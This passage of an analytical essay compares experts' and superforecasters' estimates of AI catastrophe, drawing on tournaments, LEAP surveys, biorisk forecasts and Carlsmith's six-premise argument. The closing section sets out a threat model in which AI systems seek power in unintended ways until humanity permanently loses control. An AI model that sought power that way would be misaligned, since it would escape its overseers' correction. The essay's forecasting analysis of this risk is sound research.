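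After the tournament, the organizers asked participants about AGI again in a survey without rewards or discussion. This time they defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labor, or AI that would change the world about as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070, and the median AI expert gave it 20%. Both figures are surprisingly low for groups that had expected "advanced AI" by 2060 and 2046, respectively. Participants may have thought of AGI as a much higher bar, since a system that passes a Turing test and writes code could still be far from replacing every worker.

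At least some of the 23 AI experts contradicted themselves about economic growth. The survey defined "transformative AI" as world output growing by more than 15% in a single year, and the experts gave this a median chance of 15% by 2070. When asked whether world output would grow that fast by 2100, they gave a median chance of only 5%, although an event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070. The second question didn't mention AI, but the definition in the first required only growth, so both questions were about the same event.

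The question about growth comes closest to measuring how much forecasters expect AI to change the world. In the tournament, superforecasters gave such growth by 2100 a median chance of 2.75%, and AI experts gave it 25%, though the experts' figure comes from only five people. This ninefold difference is about as large as the one on extinction and much larger than the one on AGI. It would fit the view that the groups agree AGI is coming but disagree about its power. But most of the difference disappears in the follow-up survey, which had more experts and medians of 3% for superforecasters and 5% for experts.

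### What participants argued, and what they agreed on

Some participants did reason from capability to risk. According to team summaries quoted by Hadshar, forecasters who gave higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe pointed to the rapid progress of recent decades. One team argued for a lower forecast, saying that only AGI could cause a disaster of that size and that many experts doubted existing methods would produce it. It attributed its members' different timelines to how much weight they gave the impressive systems of the previous year or two relative to 75 years of optimistic predictions.

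The debate centered on both AI capability and whether even advanced AI would have a plausible way to kill nearly everyone.

The organizers had hoped to use short-range questions to learn who was right about the long run. They asked, for example, how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024. If worried people expected much more spending than unworried people, the outcome would favor one side. Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its next steps, reports that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-range questions but disagreed strongly about the existential risks those questions were meant to predict. She concludes that at least some of the questions failed as early warnings, because when both groups make the same forecast for 2030, the outcome can't show which group is right about 2100.

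The groups' agreement about near-term AI progress is evidence that their disagreement about risk did not come from different expectations for the next few years. It is weaker evidence about expectations of capability in general, because two people can agree about 2030 while one expects progress to continue after that and the other expects it to stall. The agreement was also incomplete, since the AI experts gave two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters to the progress that AI actually made on four tests by mid-2025.

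The discussions didn't bring the groups together on extinction from AI either. Morris writes that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. On when advanced AI would arrive, the spread of superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%, but the spread among the nine AI experts who answered grew by 35%, and the groups' medians still ended fourteen years apart. The tournament therefore can't show how the risk gap would change if people agreed about timelines. Some observers blamed the continued disagreement on participants who had barely encountered the arguments.

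### Risks that have nothing to do with AI

Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear war and from biological threats. Beliefs about AI capability can't explain those differences. Experts may see civilization as more fragile, or superforecasters may habitually give low probabilities to anything dramatic. People who choose to study a danger probably also rate it higher than others do, which would raise the experts' estimates in every field. Participants who worried more about AI also worried more about other risks, so it is likely that something broader than AI contributes to the gap in estimates of AI risk.

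The gap between experts and superforecasters was clearly larger, proportionally, for AI catastrophe than for catastrophe in general, so a general tendency among experts to give higher estimates would explain only part of it. Experts gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 9%, a ratio of about 2.2. For AI catastrophe, the ratio was 5.6. If the general tendency roughly doubled experts' estimates, a further difference of about two and a half times would be specific to AI.

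The comparison is much less clear for extinction. The experts' estimate for all causes was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, a ratio of 6, which is close to the ratio of 7.9 for AI. These similar ratios don't show that a general outlook explains nearly all of the disagreement about AI, because AI makes up a large part of the all-cause total. Disagreement about AI therefore inflates the ratio that is supposed to measure the general outlook.

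The superforecasters' other answers show that they did not dismiss AI. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% compared with 2.13%), but extinction from AI was five times as likely as from nuclear weapons (0.38% compared with 0.074%). Dividing each extinction estimate by the corresponding catastrophe estimate gives a rough chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, leads to extinction, which is about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons. The AI experts' figure for AI is 25%, only slightly higher than the superforecasters'.

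Superforecasters also gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks. They put nuclear risk first only when they imagined allocating $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts, and only in the survey after the tournament. People who thought AI was mostly hype would be unlikely to answer this way. Someone with a low estimate of AI risk can therefore still think AI is the best place for additional safety spending.

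### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Several of the 38 questions with known outcomes by mid-2025 were about AI, and both groups underestimated its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the groups' probabilities with the results on four tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

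| Outcome | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters expected slower change than experts did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

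Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the typical participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

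The institute then checked whether forecasters with better short-range accuracy gave higher or lower estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Does underestimating AI discredit the low risk estimates?

It is tempting to conclude that people who were so wrong about AI progress must also be wrong about AI risk. The results do favor the AI experts' view of progress. They gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, one could multiply the four ratios:

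$$
\frac{0.214 \times 0.25 \times 0.435 \times 0.086}{0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023} \approx 65 .
$$

The same improvements in language models probably raised all four results, so the outcomes are far from independent and the evidence is weaker than odds of 65 to 1. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will see an outcome they gave 10% happen about one time in ten.

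The superforecasters were as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions, but they did worse on how fast AI would improve. Their accuracy on unrelated questions, such as the price of hydrogen, is little reason to trust their AI forecasts.

Even so, correcting the error may not change their risk estimates much. If the superforecasters adopted the AI experts' 87% chance of AGI by 2100 and kept their other beliefs, their median for extinction would rise from 0.38% to about 0.44%. Certainty about AGI would raise it to 0.51%. Their estimates for earlier dates would change by a larger factor. Their one-in-a-million estimate for 2030 would rise ninefold if they adopted the experts' AGI forecast for that year, though it would still be less than one in 100,000.

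The follow-up survey's definition of AGI leaves far more room for risk estimates to rise. If a superforecaster gives a 13% chance to AGI by 2070 and a 0.38% chance to extinction from AI by 2100, their chance of extinction given AGI by 2070 could be as high as 0.38 / 13, or 2.9%. Becoming certain that AI would replace human labor by 2070 could therefore raise their risk estimate almost to the AI experts' 3%. But the same certainty could raise an AI expert's estimate from 3% to 15% if that expert had given such AGI a 20% chance. A mistake about capability could thus make the superforecasters' estimates much too low while leaving the gap between the two groups roughly unchanged.

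High test scores also don't necessarily mean that AGI is near. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a later survey of 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. That half forecast higher scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the people with longer timelines doing very slightly better. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still expect AGI late, because they think tests are a poor guide to it. A superforecaster surprised by the Olympiad result could decide that AGI is nearer, or that winning a mathematics contest requires less general intelligence than they had thought.

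The second response can become an excuse for never changing one's mind. It is more convincing from someone who said in advance that little could be learned from test scores than from someone who discounted them only after their forecast was wrong. People have also underestimated AI companies' revenue. The respondents in Epoch AI's survey, most of whom were young AI professionals worried about catastrophe, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

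### Does the missing correlation show that capability is not the crux?

The near-zero correlations between forecasting accuracy and worry about AI don't show that beliefs about AI's abilities have little to do with worry, because being accurate is different from expecting a lot from AI. In a hypothetical example, three forecasters predict that AI will score 50, 70 and 90 on a test, and they put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 9%. AI scores 70. Their capability beliefs and risk estimates are perfectly correlated, but their accuracy has no correlation with their risk estimates, because the least and most worried forecasters missed by the same amount.

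Most people in the tournament underestimated AI progress, so those who expected the most from AI were usually the most accurate about it. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would therefore be a fair proxy for how capable someone expected AI to become. But the institute's accuracy score also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have gained points on AI and lost them on hydrogen. If such people also worry more about AI, these gains and losses could cancel, leaving almost no correlation between overall accuracy and concern about AI.

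The number of participants also limits the result. Even with scores for all 169, a correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about ±0.15, and a score based on 38 questions measures skill imprecisely, which pulls any real correlation toward zero. The result does undermine the claim that good forecasters have converged on either high or low estimates of long-range risk. Testing whether beliefs about capability are the main source of disagreement about AI risk would require correlating each participant's forecasts of AI progress with their own estimate of AI risk, preferably controlling for their estimates of nuclear and biological risk.

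The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1%. If he has affirmed it, the outcome will favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

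## Whether risk estimates rise when forecasters are asked to assume faster AI progress

Researchers can test how much beliefs about AI's abilities affect risk estimates by asking forecasters to assume that AI has reached a certain level of capability and then estimate the risk. If a person's estimate is low because they doubt AI will become that capable, it should rise under this assumption. If such doubts also explain why two groups' estimates differ, the estimates should be close once both groups make the assumption.

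Assuming faster AI progress can raise forecasters' risk estimates without bringing different groups closer to agreement. Suppose the assumption doubles everyone's estimate, from 0.4% to 0.8% in one group and from 20% to 40% in another. Capability clearly affects both groups' estimates, but the second group's is still fifty times the first's.

### What else an assumption changes

Forecasters who assume rapid AI progress also draw conclusions about the conditions in which it happened, such as that investors probably kept paying for larger systems and governments didn't stop companies from building them. These conclusions can change the risk estimate too, so the shift is not purely an effect of more capable AI.

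Take a hypothetical forecaster who thinks that only regulation matters. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% under strict regulation and 12% under weak regulation, however capable AI becomes. But she expects rapid progress mainly where regulation is weak, so she gives weak regulation an 80% chance if progress is rapid and a 30% chance if it is slow. Her two estimates are

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{rapid}) &= 0.8 \times 12\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 10\%, \\
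P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{slow}) &= 0.3 \times 12\% + 0.7 \times 2\% = 5\% .
\end{aligned}
$$

A forecaster's estimate can double even if she thinks capability itself makes no difference to the risk. The error can also go the other way. Someone who thinks AI can become very capable only after developers learn to control it will raise their estimate less than the added capability alone would justify.

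Forecasters who consider scenarios of slow and fast AI progress side by side may also guess that their answers are supposed to differ. Nobody can check both answers, because only one of the scenarios can happen.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked for forecasts of this kind in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also took part. Participants receive background data with each question and explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute rewards accuracy on questions that it can check.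 The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

About 28% of the experts who responded, compared with 14% of those invited, had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight, the overall results barely changed. But they checked this on the first three surveys, which contained no question about catastrophe. Ties to the movement could affect risk estimates much more than forecasts of electricity use or drug sales.

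Several LEAP questions use three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that doesn't replace human work. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Even the slow one includes progress beyond 2025, such as systems that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Comparing the slow and rapid scenarios therefore doesn't show what the risk would be if AI stopped improving.

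The first LEAP report wrongly presented experts' answers about these scenarios as the scenarios' probabilities. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% for the rapid scenario if they expected that share of the panel to choose it.

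After critics, including titotal, pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* to report that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 23% and 28% figures would work as weights for combining the risk estimates under each scenario only if nearly all panelists will agree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

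In its ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The 2022 tournament used the same threshold. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates under scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress.

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
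|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Assuming faster progress clearly raises experts' estimates. The ratio for 2030 is less reliable than the others because it depends on an estimate of 0.08%, and people's estimates of such small probabilities vary greatly with the format of the question.

Among people who share these conditional estimates for 2100, overall risk estimates could differ at most fivefold because of beliefs about progress up to 2030, and only if one person were certain of slow progress and another of rapid progress. More realistic differences in those beliefs would have a much smaller effect. If we leave out the moderate scenario for simplicity, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. Someone who gives it a 40% chance would put the risk at 5.2%, less than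 one and a half times as high. The gap in the 2023 exchange was far larger, with the concerned participants ending at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

Risk estimates may depend more on which experts are asked than on whether they assume rapid progress. LEAP's median expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 when assuming rapid progress, while the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% without being asked to assume any particular pace. The comparison is rough because the 2022 group was small and worked under different conditions, but it suggests that an economist or policy researcher who accepts rapid progress may still be less worried than a typical AI expert in the tournament.

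The institute also asked about a catastrophe from any cause, and the median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100 under rapid progress. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

Assuming faster progress seems to raise experts' estimates of AI risk while leaving their estimates of risk from other causes about the same. Under rapid progress, AI accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points of total risk, which leaves 5 for everything else. Under slow progress, AI risk is 2% and makes up 30% of the total, which implies a total of about 6.7% and leaves about 4.7 points for everything else. These figures are approximate because the calculation combines medians from different questions. If the assumption had simply made experts more pessimistic in general, both parts should have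 risen.

Respondents who attributed a larger share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Those who attributed a smaller share to AI thought the risks unrelated to it were substantial.

The institute's summary gives the scenario estimates only for experts, so it can't show whether superforecasters' and experts' estimates move closer together when both groups assume rapid progress. That comparison would more directly test whether beliefs about AI capability explain the gap between them.

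### Why faster progress raises the estimate

Both optimistic and pessimistic LEAP forecasters wrote that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Slow progress can also lower an estimate for 2100 by making it less likely that dangerous AI exists by then.

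Under rapid progress, the experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 is five percentage points higher than their estimate for 2050. Under slow progress, it is only one point higher, so the slow-progress estimate doesn't catch up, as it should if slow progress only postponed the danger. Subtracting medians is imprecise, but experts seem to treat slow progress before 2030 as evidence that AI will be less dangerous, or less likely to become very capable, for the rest of the century.

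The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, knew of no survey that had asked how AI risk varies with timelines, so he invited others to answer and posted his own estimates. His estimates separate the effect of AGI arriving earlier from the effect of it arriving at all.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Existential catastrophe if it does | Contribution to total risk |
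|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **50.45%** |

Lifland's estimate of total catastrophic risk depends only slightly on when AGI arrives. It would fall to 45% if he became certain that AGI would arrive after 2060 and rise to 60% if he became certain that it would arrive in 2025–2030. Timing matters much more for his estimate of the risk by 2060. Assuming that catastrophe would follow soon after AGI, that estimate is about 33%, but it would be 60% if he were certain that AGI would arrive in 2025–2030 and zero if he were certain that it would arrive after 2060.

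He gave a 10% chance that alignment would turn out to be easy, in which case he expected timelines to matter little. He expected them to matter more if success required hard technical work, because longer timelines would leave more time for it. He was less sure that delay would help governments and companies cooperate, because the developers leading by then might not care about alignment at all.

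LEAP's experts give risk estimates that differ fivefold between slow and rapid progress, while Lifland's highest estimate is less than one and a half times his lowest. This is partly because he assumes AGI arrives in every row, whereas under LEAP's slow scenario it may never arrive. His estimates are also too high to multiply by five without exceeding 100%. Other people with very high risk estimates could also change them little when their timelines change.

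### Less severe harms

The ninth survey also covered harms far smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity.

| Question | No scenario assumed | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | – | – |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI (experts) | – | 2026: $25 billion; 2028: $35 billion; 2031: $46 billion | 2026: $31 billion; 2028: $50 billion; 2031: $70 billion |
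| Authoritarian states among the ten largest economies by 2040 | About two, as now (experts and superforecasters) | – | 25% chance of at least four; 5% chance of at least five (experts) |

Forecasts of cybercrime are higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress, by a factor of 1.24 for 2026, 1.43 for 2028 and 1.52 for 2031. The assumed pace of progress affects these forecasts less than it affects forecasts of catastrophe, probably because criminals already steal a great deal without advanced AI. Losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. Respondents expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, for instance through deepfakes and personalized messages.

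A high estimate for the event that kills 50 people is weak evidence that a forecaster believes AI will become very capable. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems. A mediocre AI system could make a fatal error in a power grid if people trusted it too much. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype could therefore expect a serious accident and still think extinction very unlikely.

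The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such restrictions might slow AI progress and also make it safer, so this belief could affect risk estimates under both slow and rapid progress.

### Whether groups that expect AGI sooner see more risk

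In the eighth survey, held from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both give such agreement before 2100 an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

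These dates are earlier than ordinary timelines because they assume AGI arrives before 2100. If experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that probability falls by 2050, they give it about a 40% chance by 2050. They also put three-quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, which implies about a 60% chance by then, so their overall chance reaches 50% between those two dates.

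The table below combines the eighth survey with the question about harmful events from the ninth.

| Median forecast or share of group | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI-driven event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
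| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Superforecasters give the earliest dates for advanced AI and the highest chance of a harmful event, while the public gives the latest date and the lowest chance. This order would be expected if believing AI will arrive sooner raised risk estimates, but with three groups it would also occur by chance one time in six. The three-year difference on AGI between experts and superforecasters is also too small to explain much of the difference in their risk estimates.

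The pattern may not hold for catastrophe. In 2022, superforecasters gave much lower estimates of AI catastrophe than AI experts did. A group can expect more fatal accidents but fewer disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. The group most likely to expect a harmful event is also the most optimistic about AI's overall effect. Superforecasters seem to expect AI to do more good and more harm, whereas the public expects AI to be less capable but still views its effects less favorably.

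Many respondents answer several LEAP surveys, so the institute could correlate each expert's forecast date for AGI with the same expert's estimate of catastrophic risk, instead of using these group medians.

### How the panel's forecasts have changed since 2025

The panel has twice used a ten-level scale by the writer Nate Silver to forecast AI's impact. Electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century", and agriculture is at level 9, a "technology of the millennium". Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the mean level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' mean rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly rose, from 7.18 to 7.25.

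About 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more. The first three surveys included no question about catastrophe, so nobody can check whether people who came to expect a greater impact also became more worried.

Experts may still be underestimating the pace of progress, as forecasters did in the 2022 tournament. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that a score of 33% meant solving five of 15 problems, and that four earlier models had together already solved three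 of those five. The error looks more dramatic than it was because the test is small.

### Biological risk before and after AI matched virologists

Forecasters sometimes learn that an event they were asked to imagine has already happened. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models might make biological disasters more likely. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

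In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Generalist forecasters gave similar estimates. If the annual risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic in that time would be about 3% at the lower estimate and 14% at the higher one.

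The estimates depended almost as much on how companies and governments would respond to the danger. The median expert estimate was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts produce a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Two people who agree about what AI can do could therefore give estimates that differ threefold because they disagree about whether companies and governments will take these measures.

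Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the conditional forecasts were a good guide to later estimates, those estimates should have been closer to 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that risk estimates did not rise after o3 matched the virologists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked about a somewhat broader event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was still 0.3%.

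The two surveys had different participants, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. The second group may not have known about o3's result. People may also imagine a more impressive system when they assume a high test score than they see when a real system achieves one. In that case, conditional forecasts would exaggerate how much risk estimates rise when capability improves.

Parry and colleagues also measured how people responded to real evidence about capability. The nonprofit Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use language models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically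 significant.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of estimates also narrowed considerably, perhaps because participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result.

Next, forecasters considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold increase in the success rate raised the estimate a little more than fourfold. The three estimates lie roughly on a straight line, which would give a risk of about 0.2% if no novices succeeded. Most of the 0.3% therefore seems to come from dangers that don't depend on AI helping novices, such as laboratory accidents.

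### Whether groups converge when both assume faster AI research

A small 2025 study by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute directly tested whether making the same assumption brings two groups' estimates closer together. Eight experts with experience in AI forecasting or research and ten superforecasters considered the possibility that AI systems would speed up AI research. They estimated the chance that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

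METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines additional computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better methods halve the computing power required for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When both groups assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. So the two groups disagreed about acceleration mainly because they disagreed about whether AI could do such projects.

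Asking participants to assume that AI would beat people at day-long research tasks had little effect on their risk estimates, because many already expected this to happen by 2027.

METR asked superforecasters and experts about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%, at least 36 times as high. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration in AI progress, so the ratio between them stayed roughly the same.

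The exact medians mean little because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. METR also chose experts with experience forecasting AI trends, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. METR included a doubling of energy use as a sign of extremely rapid growth, which isn't necessarily harmful. But the gap is too large for a modest change in either group's median to remove it.

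The experts generally took the assumption of a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI would exist, but the superforecasters were divided about this, so some of the remaining gap could come from different beliefs about capability. The superforecasters also doubted that AGI would cause such large changes in energy use or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention to prevent them.

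## Which steps in the argument for catastrophe account for the gap

Splitting a risk estimate in two puts everything after the arrival of capable AI into a single number. People who disagree about that number may disagree about whether AI systems will seek power, how much damage they could do, or whether people would stop them in time. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) separates these questions by breaking the argument for catastrophe into six premises and giving a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Reviewers and superforecasters later gave their own probabilities for the same premises, so readers can find the steps on which they disagree.

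### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. By 2070, according to the argument:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
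2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
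6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's probabilities for his premises multiply to about 5%. If he had been certain of the first premise and kept his other numbers, his estimate would have been about 8%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

None of Carlsmith's premises deals only with how people respond. He expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, so trillion-dollar damage would usually mean that people had ignored those warnings. Permanent loss of power would mean that people had also failed to contain the larger failures. He thought people might well contain them, for example by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems outright.

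### How reviewers and superforecasters answered

Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own estimates. In a separate project, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the argument. They worked alone at first, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. The table gives the superforecasters' final medians and the answers of ten of the reviewers, in order of their overall estimates.

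| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
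| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

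A second anonymous reviewer, some of whose answers were ambiguous, put the total probability of catastrophe below 0.001%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, merged several premises and put the total above 77%.

Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel were the only reviewers in the table who put the chance that capable systems would be feasible by 2070 below 50%, and all three gave overall estimates of 2% or less. But Thorstad, whose overall estimate was by far the lowest, gave capable systems a higher chance than Lifland did.

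### Dividing the gap among the premises

When each person's total is the product of their answers, the ratio between two totals is the product of the ratios at each step. Lifland's estimate is about 74 times Garfinkel's:

$$
\frac{65}{30} \times \frac{90}{80} \times \frac{75}{15} \times \frac{90}{50} \times \frac{80}{30} \times \frac{95}{75} \approx 74 .
$$

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each premise has a share of the gap and the shares add up to 100%. For people $A$ and $B$, with answers $a_i$ and $b_i$ to premise $i$ and totals $P_A$ and $P_B$,

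$$
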